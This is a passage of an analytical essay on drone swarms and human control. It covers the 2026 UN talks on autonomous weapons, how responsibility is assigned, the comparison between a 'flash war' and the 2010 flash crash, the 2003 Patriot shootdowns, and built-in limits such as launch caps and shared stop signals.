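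By August 2026 the draft went further. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) pointed to a paragraph that banned the use of autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Another paragraph required predictability, traceability and explainability. Reynolds could not predict how his flocks would behave from their rules, so such a ban might affect some cooperating swarms more than a weapon with a fixed list of targets. But a swarm whose members take unpredictable paths inside a boundary can still have predictable effects if it can attack only what a person has marked.

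The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. Their chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the result for governments a week later, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The agreed text requires human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and arrangements for responsibility. People must also be able to understand the weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

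The consensus covers different ideas of control. Russia said that human control was important but that each state should choose its form. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the text did not require constant direct human control over every phase of a weapon's operation. On that reading, an operator who marks three tanks and then only watches would probably meet the requirement. A commander who exercises much less control, approving only a description of a target before launch, might also meet it.

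The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November. Governments gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). They did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries had supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

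The ICRC regretted the outcome and noted that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. Those votes could not bind the treaty's members. For now, no international rule specifically on autonomous weapons sets how many drones an operator may release or how long the operator must spend on each target. The general law of war still applies. The United States and Russia argue that it is enough, according to a March Reuters report in ThePrint.

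### Limits set before launch

If people can't check each target in the final seconds, they can restrict in advance what the drones may attack, where and for how long. The ICRC recommended all three limits in 2021. In August 2026 it again proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature".

Unlike a tank, a pickup is not military by nature, though it becomes a lawful target when soldiers use it to carry a machine gun. The ICRC's rule would therefore have barred software from selecting any pickup as a target on its own, including the Hiluxes that seem to have caused the drones' errors in June. This would restrict armed forces, because fighters in pickups are common and only a person could then select them as targets. The rule also wouldn't prevent recognition errors.

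Limiting the area in which drones operate makes it possible to know more about what they could encounter. The drone type that Meier says the Florida test used has a range of 25 kilometres. A circle of that radius covers almost 2,000 square kilometres. No planner can check an area that large for civilians, but a planner could check a square with sides of 1 kilometre. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that in September a Swedish drone picked its own target and bombed it, but relied on a map that a person had drawn.

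The software must also enforce the boundary. In June some drones proposed pickups outside it, although a simple check of each vehicle's position against the boundary could have removed those proposals before a commander saw them. The check depends on the accuracy of the drone's position estimate. If the estimate can be wrong by 100 metres, planners should shrink the permitted square by 100 metres on every side, which leaves 0.64 square kilometres.

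The more time passes after a check, the more likely it is to be outdated. Suppose a planner confirms that the square is free of civilians. If civilians enter it at random, once every 30 minutes on average, the chance that at least one enters within 3 minutes is 1 − e^(−3/30), or about 10%. Within 20 minutes, roughly the flight time of the drones in Florida, the chance is about 49%.

All these limits make a swarm less flexible, and they work best where a commander needs autonomy least, such as in an empty field containing three tanks, which is easy to describe in advance. A town where soldiers and residents share the streets is harder to describe, and limiting the swarm to a small area and a short flight there still leaves the recognition software with the difficult task of distinguishing civilians from soldiers.

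### Who answers for the attack

The law of war places duties on people and states, not machines. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists the main ones: to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions to protect them. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.

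Burak Oktenli argues in the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) that a swarm's architecture can diffuse responsibility. Legal responsibility, in his account, depends on a human decision with foreseeable results. Engineers and commanders determine long before a flight how the drones' separate readings will combine into one action, and they may choose a design in which nobody decides on a particular target. A commander cannot look back afterwards and find a decision that the design never called for. He compares three designs:

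- Each drone attacks only when its own conditions for a target have been met. Oktenli thinks responsibility is fairly easy to trace here, because the system records explicit human confirmations.
- The group succeeds if enough drones reach their targets. The conduct of one drone doesn't reveal whether the whole attack was lawful, so responsibility spreads over the group and the people behind it.
- A leader coordinates and the others follow. The decision is easy to locate, but an enemy who deceives the leader misleads every follower, and the person who set up the leader may not have understood what the followers would do.

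The number of people involved also makes accountability harder. Oktenli cites a 2022 study by Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who counted this among four reasons why accountability is hard when weapons act autonomously. Programmers, testers, buyers and commanders all play a part, and each can blame the others.

The argument is plausible, but the first design conflates a drone meeting its own conditions with a human confirming the target. A drone can meet its conditions because its software identifies a tank with 95% confidence, without anyone confirming it. Human confirmation makes an attack traceable, and any of the three designs could include it. In Florida, an investigator would know which operator clicked on which tank, whether a leader guided the drones or they organised themselves. Architecture matters more when the drones find the targets.

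Oktenli recommends that the legal review required for every new weapon establish where a human makes a judgement in each mode of operation. He also wants tamper-proof records of when the sensors disagreed, the software's confidence level and when each step took place. In the case of the white pickups, such records could show, for example, how closely the trucks matched the software's definition of a target. They would not reveal that an enemy had been feeding the drones false information, because the records would look normal if the deception worked.

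The reply to the worry that swarms diffuse responsibility is that the commander who releases a swarm is responsible for that decision, however the drones divide the work. Oktenli accepts that this is the law. A commander who uses a swarm has the same duties as one who orders an artillery strike, and the state remains responsible for unlawful acts by its forces. He thinks the difficulty is practical.

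The comparison with artillery fits the tank demonstration well. A gunner can't call back a shell, but people are still responsible for where it lands. Drones locked on to a chosen tank are in some ways easier to answer for, because the operator sees a live picture before release and may be able to disarm them on the way. The comparison is weaker for drones that search an area, since a shell doesn't pick another target in flight.

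Much then depends on what the commander could foresee. A commander who knows about the pickups in June and sends the same software into a town without a human check has knowingly taken a risk. A commander whose drones fail in a way that no test had revealed may not be guilty of a crime, even if the state owes compensation. If a swarm is so unpredictable that its commander cannot estimate its effects, the duty to take precautions is a reason not to release it at all. The reply closes much of the gap in principle, but only if testing is honest and commanders know the results.

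In practice, the blame may fall on someone with less power. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review mainly about drones in disaster response, Longo (2026) warns that blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system when roles are not clearly assigned. Researchers call this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. An operator with 10 seconds to check five drones is in this position. If one of the drones hits a civilian, an investigator should ask who set the number of drones and the release distance before asking why the operator missed the mistake.

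## Swarm against swarm: the flash crash comparison

The targets in the American tests of 2026 could not react to the drones attacking them. When one swarm attacks another, each has to adjust to the enemy's movements as well as to its own members. Some writers argue that people could not oversee such a fight. Their argument has five steps:

1. Machines react faster than people, so a side that waits for human decisions acts later than one that doesn't.
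2. It is hard to predict how a group will behave from the rules its members follow.
3. Neither side knows the other's software, so neither can test how the two swarms will behave together.
4. A side that pauses so that people can think gives its enemy free time.
5. People therefore cannot oversee the fight while it is happening.

Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, made the best-known version of this argument. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he described a "battlefield singularity", a term he credits to Chinese scholars, as the point at which war becomes too fast for humans to control. He pictured thousands of drones on both sides of a front responding to each other while other software picks out moving targets. People would be like a coach on the sidelines, who can change the general instructions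 but can't intervene in the play.

Scharre's "flash war" is a more specific danger, in which opposing automated systems react to each other so quickly that fighting escalates before people can stop it. The name comes from stock market flash crashes. He had already made the comparison in Foreign Policy (2018), where he pointed out that battlefields have nothing like the circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too quickly.

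He expects the shift to take several decades. He thinks armed forces will keep some choice about how they use autonomy, but he worries that competition will narrow it. He quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked how America would respond if its competitors relied on machines that made faster but worse decisions.

Speed alone is an old problem. Warships have had automatic modes for shooting down missiles since the 1980s, because several may arrive from different directions and leave the crew too little time to respond. When two swarms fight, each also faces an opponent whose software adapts. Scharre warns that a system may work well in tests and still interact with the enemy's in ways nobody has seen. Governments can count each other's tanks and ships, but may not know whose swarm software is better until they fight. He thinks this could make wars more likely, because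 the two sides could more easily disagree about who would win.

### Two rules that escalate together

An invented example shows why the enemy's software matters. Suppose Blue and Red each have 100 drones hovering on their own side of a border. Blue's software sends 15 drones forward for every ten Red drones it detects advancing, while Red's sends eight for every ten of Blue's. Red's rule looks cautious because it always sends fewer drones than it detects.

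Ten Red drones drift towards the border by mistake. Blue responds with 1.5 times Red's number, and Red responds with 0.8 times Blue's. Blue therefore sends 15, Red increases its group to 12, Blue goes to 18, Red to about 14 and Blue to about 22. Each round multiplies both sides' numbers by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. If each side takes two seconds to respond, Blue's rule calls for more than 100 drones after 46 seconds, so by then its whole swarm is on the way.

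If Red sent only six drones for every ten, each round would multiply the numbers by 0.9 and the incident would die down. Whether the incident escalates depends on both sides' rules, and Blue knows only its own. Blue's testers could assume this response from Red, simulate the border a thousand times, and never see an escalation.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The official account of the best-known flash crash is the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the two American regulators that oversee futures and shares. The crash began with the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows an index of 500 large American companies. The main events were these:

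- At 2:32 in the afternoon, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth over $4 billion, to protect itself against falling prices. The program set its rate of sale at 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute. It had no limit on price or time.
- High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. They normally hold few contracts for long, so they soon sold them again, often to each other.
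- These resales raised the trading volume, and the program responded by selling faster. In the four and a half minutes before the pause, the price fell by more than 5%.
- Just before the pause, high-frequency traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.
- At 2:45:28, an automatic mechanism at the exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds.

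The selling program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. If traders exchanged 50,000 contracts in one minute, it would try to sell 4,500 in the next. If they then passed the same contracts around until the volume reached 100,000, it would try to sell 9,000, although there were no more real buyers than before.

During the pause, some of the pressure to sell eased and more buyers came forward. Prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33, according to the inquiry, as quoted by Drum (2010). The selling program had not changed, and it kept selling for several minutes while prices rose.

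Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the futures regulator, stressed in *Crash Cart* (2010) that the program was not the only cause and that there was "no one culprit". Bad economic news from Europe had already made traders nervous, and sellers were struggling to find buyers. Traders who profit from price differences between markets then spread the disruption to other exchanges within minutes. Many individual shares continued to fall after the E-Mini had stabilised, and some sold for a cent.

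As with Blue and Red, the danger in the flash crash came from the combination of rules and did not require a malfunction. High-frequency traders seem to have behaved much as they had on the three previous days, and the selling program followed its users' instructions.

The crash supports the claim that automated systems can amplify each other's reactions faster than people can intervene. But a mechanism that people had built stopped the fall in the E-Mini. The exchange had decided in advance what kind of price movement would trigger a halt, so nobody had to understand the crash in those few seconds. The earlier *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* had called for more standardised "deep breath mechanisms" of this kind.

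### How far the comparison applies to war

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one type of military AI does not always apply to another. Comparing trading software with drones requires the same caution. The table lists the most important differences.

| Question | Flash crash | Two swarms |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop both sides at once? | The exchange | Nobody, unless the sides have agreed on a way |
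| How often can the machines act? | Traders can resell the same contract many times | An exploding drone can attack only once |
| How quickly can they act? | Within thousandths of a second | Decisions may be as fast, but drones take seconds or minutes to arrive |
| Can people undo the result? | The exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades | They can't undo deaths or destruction |
| How can it spread? | Through traders who work in several markets | Through other weapons, and through leaders who misread the fight |

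The lack of a shared exchange is the strongest reason to think war would be worse. An exchange can stop every trader at the same moment, so nobody loses by obeying, but a commander can stop only one side. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that there is no way to call a timeout in war. Suppose two swarms are 4 kilometres apart and fly towards each other, each at 20 metres per second. If Blue's drones stop for ten seconds, Red's get 200 metres closer and may find stationary targets.

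However, drones also have to fly to their targets, and at 20 metres per second a drone moves 2 centimetres in a thousandth of a second. The two swarms would meet after 100 seconds. If an operator needed 4 seconds to check each enemy drone, as in the earlier time budget, they could check only 25 of the 100 drones before then. They would still have time for one decision about the whole swarm, such as whether to recall it. Once the swarms were mixed together and drones were turning within metres of each other, even that decision might come too late to prevent most of the losses.

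In her summary of the interview she conducted, Rodriguez contrasts physical warfare, which is "bound by logistics", with cyberwarfare, which already moves at machine speed. Drones need batteries or fuel, and people have to build and transport them.

These limits wouldn't necessarily stop an escalation early. Only about 14 minutes passed between the start of the selling program and the pause in the E-Mini, and the Blue and Red example took less than a minute. But the limits do restrict the damage. A hundred drones with one explosive charge each can make at most a hundred attacks, all within the drones' range. In the example, Blue cannot escalate further once it has sent all hundred drones.

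A flash war between small drones alone would therefore be short and local. It could become a larger war if missiles or aircraft joined in automatically, or if leaders mistook an accidental clash for a deliberate attack. Long-range drones and large stockpiles would also weaken the physical limits.

Scharre worries about this happening in a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Governments can tell soldiers to defend themselves without starting a war, and trust them to work out what that means on the spot. He doubts that AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way. The Blue software in the example had no such instruction. It had a ratio of 15 to ten and no information showing that the first Red drones had come by mistake.

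### Counting the interactions

People who claim that a fight between swarms is too complex to follow often point to how quickly the number of possible interactions grows. A swarm of 100 drones contains 4,950 pairs (100 × 99 / 2). Two such swarms contain 9,900 same-side pairs and 10,000 opposing pairs (100 × 100), for a total of 19,900.

Blue's engineers know both drones' software in only 4,950 of those pairs, about a quarter. In just over half, they know one drone's software and have to guess the other's. In the rest, they know neither.

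The number of possible states grows much faster. If each drone can be searching, attacking or returning, one drone has three states, two have nine and 100 have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A computer that checked a trillion of these combinations every second would need more than 10²⁸ years to check them all. Two swarms of 100 drones have about 3 × 10⁹⁵ combinations, without counting the drones' positions or speeds. No test programme could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

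But the difficulty is smaller than these counts imply. Many pairs never come within range of each other, and a drone following Reynolds's rules responds only to its near neighbours. Many of the combinations are also equivalent in practice. If the drones are identical, a commander may want to know how many are attacking but not which ones.

A system can have a large number of states and still be predictable. A litre of air contains far more molecules than a swarm has drones, and nobody can track them all, but engineers can calculate its pressure accurately from a few measurements. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025) discusses a related idea from the complexity scientist Stuart Kauffman, who holds that behaviour that looks chaotic has a hidden order. The laws that describe this order are probabilistic.

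Averages are reliable only if the parts are not too closely linked. Suppose each of 100 drones spends a third of its time attacking, so on average about 33 are attacking at any moment. The table shows how far the actual number could vary.

| How the drones change mode | Number attacking at a given moment |
|---|---|
| Each one changes independently | 24 to 42, about 95% of the time |
| Ten groups of ten, with each group changing together | 10 to 60, about 95% of the time |
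| All 100 copy one drone | None two-thirds of the time, all 100 one-third of the time |

All three swarms have the same number of drones, the same possible modes and the same average number of attackers. A commander could plan around that average in the first swarm, but in the last it never occurs. Military swarms probably fall between these extremes, because engineers link the drones so they can respond to each other. Near the transition that Verdoucq and colleagues studied, a small disturbance can move the whole group.

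An enemy will also look for ways to make predictions based on the average fail. If Red discovers a movement that makes Blue's drones all turn back together, Red can use it repeatedly. Air pressure is easier to predict partly because no opponent is trying to disrupt it.

An average may help a commander estimate how many drones it will take to hold off an attack, but not predict whether one of them will hit an ambulance. The commander also has to worry about such rare cases if the drones can attack vehicles in a town, but less so if they can attack only other drones over empty ground.

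Hälterlein cites concerns that interactions within and between swarms make unpredictable events, and therefore escalation, more likely. He argues that a swarm modelled on nature inherits nature's risks along with its useful properties. His evidence comes mainly from American military documents and robotics literature, so it explains the concern better than it shows how often swarms would escalate.

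### A defensive swarm at an American exercise

Evidence from one swarm facing another was still limited in late 2026. In September, Lockheed Martin (2026) announced that it had demonstrated a defensive swarm at T-REX, a US Army event for trying out new technology. The arms manufacturer calls the system CARI, short for Coordinated Autonomous Remote Intercept. It works in this order:

1. A radar detects an approaching swarm and sends the data to CARI's software.
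2. The software instructs a launcher on a truck to release the defending drones automatically.
3. It calculates where they should form a three-dimensional "wall" in the attackers' path and assigns tasks to the drones. They avoid each other on the way.
4. If the attackers turn, speed up or split into groups, the software recalculates the positions and the wall changes shape.
5. If the operator switches the swarm to another mode, the defending drones can lock on to individual attackers and intercept them.

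This is collaboration, because the software divides a shared task among the drones, although they also use flocking rules to reach their positions. Lockheed says one operator can manage the swarm and it needs little human input. The operator still chooses when to switch from blocking to interception, but launching is automatic, and that is the stage when the defender may have the least time.

The company reports that the wall remained effective when two drones temporarily lost their connection. It doesn't say how many drones there were, so the result is hard to judge. Losing two drones out of five would be a much more severe test than losing two out of 50. The company also doesn't report how many attackers the wall blocked or how long the swarm took to respond. It says the defending drones can lock on to attackers but doesn't report that any of them hit one.

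The demonstration seems to be good evidence that a swarm can adjust to another group's movements. It is weaker evidence about what happens when both sides adapt, which is the hardest part of the problem, because Lockheed does not say whether the attackers reacted to the wall. They may have been programmed to split at a set time whatever the defenders did.

A more informative trial would have two teams write their software without seeing each other's code. Before each flight, both commanders would write down what they expected to happen and which events would make them stop. Many flights against several opponents would show how often the commanders were right. The organisers could also measure whether an order to stop arrived in time to make a difference.

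Lockheed's announcement doesn't contradict Scharre's prediction, made less than a year earlier, that the shift would take decades. He was describing autonomous fighting on the scale of an entire front, while the demonstration used a launcher that Lockheed calls modest.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The American Patriot air defence system shows how people have supervised fast automated weapons in combat, although it is not a swarm. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In another incident, an American fighter pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

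Hawley (2007) examined the shootdowns for the US Army Research Laboratory in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Of the 11 targets that American Patriot units fired at during the main fighting, nine were ballistic missiles and the other two were these aircraft.

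The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, found several causes. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft worked badly, and the batteries had poor links to other sensors and headquarters. The Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The Board thought such a design would be needed in a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired only nine missiles at the areas the Patriots defended, while friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

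Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is only one in 20,500, but they made up 18% of the American Patriot engagements because real targets were also rare. An automated swarm with a small error rate can therefore still be dangerous if it operates for long periods among friendly or civilian aircraft.

The crew that shot down the Tornado took part in the decision to fire. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news report, summarises an American investigation which concluded that the crew fired because they thought they were under attack, and that they followed their procedures and rules of engagement. The investigators found that the Tornado's identification equipment had failed. According to FlightGlobal, the British inquiry suspected a power failure, though the equipment appeared normal to the aircrew.

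FlightGlobal also reports that the battery was in "autonomous mode" and connects this to the battery's communications equipment, so the term probably means the battery was operating without its usual links to other units. It does not show that the battery fired without a person.

Hawley calls the human problem "automation bias", an unjustified reliance on what a machine recommends. He traces it to decisions made long before the war. Earlier tests had shown that the Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but they did not lead to adequate changes in the software or operators' training. The Army drilled crews in routines, and the Patriot's culture encouraged them to react quickly and trust the system "without question". As engineers added automation over the years, the operators' job changed from controlling the weapon to supervising it, but the Army did not adapt their training.

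The incident with the American fighter is the closest to a fight between two automated systems, although a pilot fired the weapon. Both sides belonged to the same armed forces and could have known everything about each other's equipment, yet they failed to recognise each other. Opposing swarms would have the same difficulty identifying each other, and each side would also be trying to deceive the other.

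These cases show that having a person in the loop does not guarantee effective oversight, but not that oversight is impossible. Better identification, communications and training could have made the mistakes less likely. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* reports that during the war, commanders barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes. The Defense Science Board later recommended more operator control.

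But this remedy was easier to adopt in Iraq than it would be against a swarm. Nine missiles in 30 days is about one every three days. If crews had to consider each of 100 drones arriving within a few minutes, some would probably get through, so commanders would be under pressure to turn the automatic mode back on.

### Where people can still intervene

Humans who can't control individual drones can still have some control over the swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli argue that directly steering each robot is impossible and would defeat the purpose of using a swarm, so human involvement has to shift to the swarm as a whole. Hälterlein finds that the American military is also moving towards less direct and less centralised command. He describes it as trying to avoid both too little control and so much that it would suppress the swarm's useful behaviour.

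A commander could, for example, order a swarm to hold a river line and let the drones work out their positions. If the fight went badly, the commander could move the line or recall the swarm. The commander would need a reliable warning that something is wrong and a working radio link, but wouldn't have to follow 19,900 pairs. Experiments on how well operators understand a swarm suggest that commanders can't count on getting that warning.

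Limits built in beforehand don't depend on either. Suppose Blue's software can't send more than 30 drones forward without a person's approval. In the border example, Blue reaches this limit after 18 seconds. Red then sends 24 drones, eight for every ten it faces, and the numbers stop rising. Blue's engineers don't need to know Red's rule for the limit to work.

The limit puts Blue at a disadvantage if Red is attacking deliberately, because Red could send 60 drones against Blue's 30. If the swarms are 4 kilometres apart, Blue's commander has over a minute to decide whether to release the other 70. But if they are only a few hundred metres apart, the commander might have to either approve the release without understanding the situation or accept heavy losses.

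Limited flight time creates another opportunity for a human decision. Small drones like those in Florida can fly for only about 20 minutes, so requiring a person to launch the next group would interrupt an escalation without needing the enemy's agreement. This rule would be harder to apply to a system like CARI, which is meant to launch automatically. One compromise would be to allow automatic launches only for drones that block attackers or intercept them over the defender's own ground.

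An agreed pause would be most like the stock exchange's trading halt, since it would stop both sides. Both swarms could be built to obey the same stop signal, but the signal would have to get through jamming and be impossible for either side to forge. If Red could send a false signal that stopped only Blue's drones, Blue would be safer without a stop signal. Governments could instead agree by telephone to recall their swarms, but this would take much longer than 100 seconds. It might prevent a second clash but would be too slow to stop the first.

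Rivals might find it easier to agree in peacetime to keep armed swarms away from a border, or to announce exercises. In Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre asks whether the United States, Russia and China could agree on any such rules. According to Rodriguez, Scharre now considers circuit breakers vital, but he says in the interview that there is no good way to call a halt in war. The two views are compatible if each side builds circuit breakers into its own weapons.

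UN discussions have also left the matter open. The chair's summary of a 2016 meeting of experts said it would be "unclear how meaningful human control could be maintained" when swarms multiplied the effect of autonomous weapons. In 2020, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli concluded that swarming does not inevitably remove human control.

Their conclusion is easier to defend for one swarm than for two. They mainly discuss interactions between members of the same swarm, whose designers can choose how it divides tasks and test the result. Blue's designers can't choose or test Red's architecture, but they can still restrict their own swarm. If each Blue drone carries one charge and cannot cross the river, and Blue may send only 30 without approval, the commander knows roughly where those drones can attack and that they can make at most 30 attacks. This remains true however Red's software behaves, as long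 as Blue's limits work.
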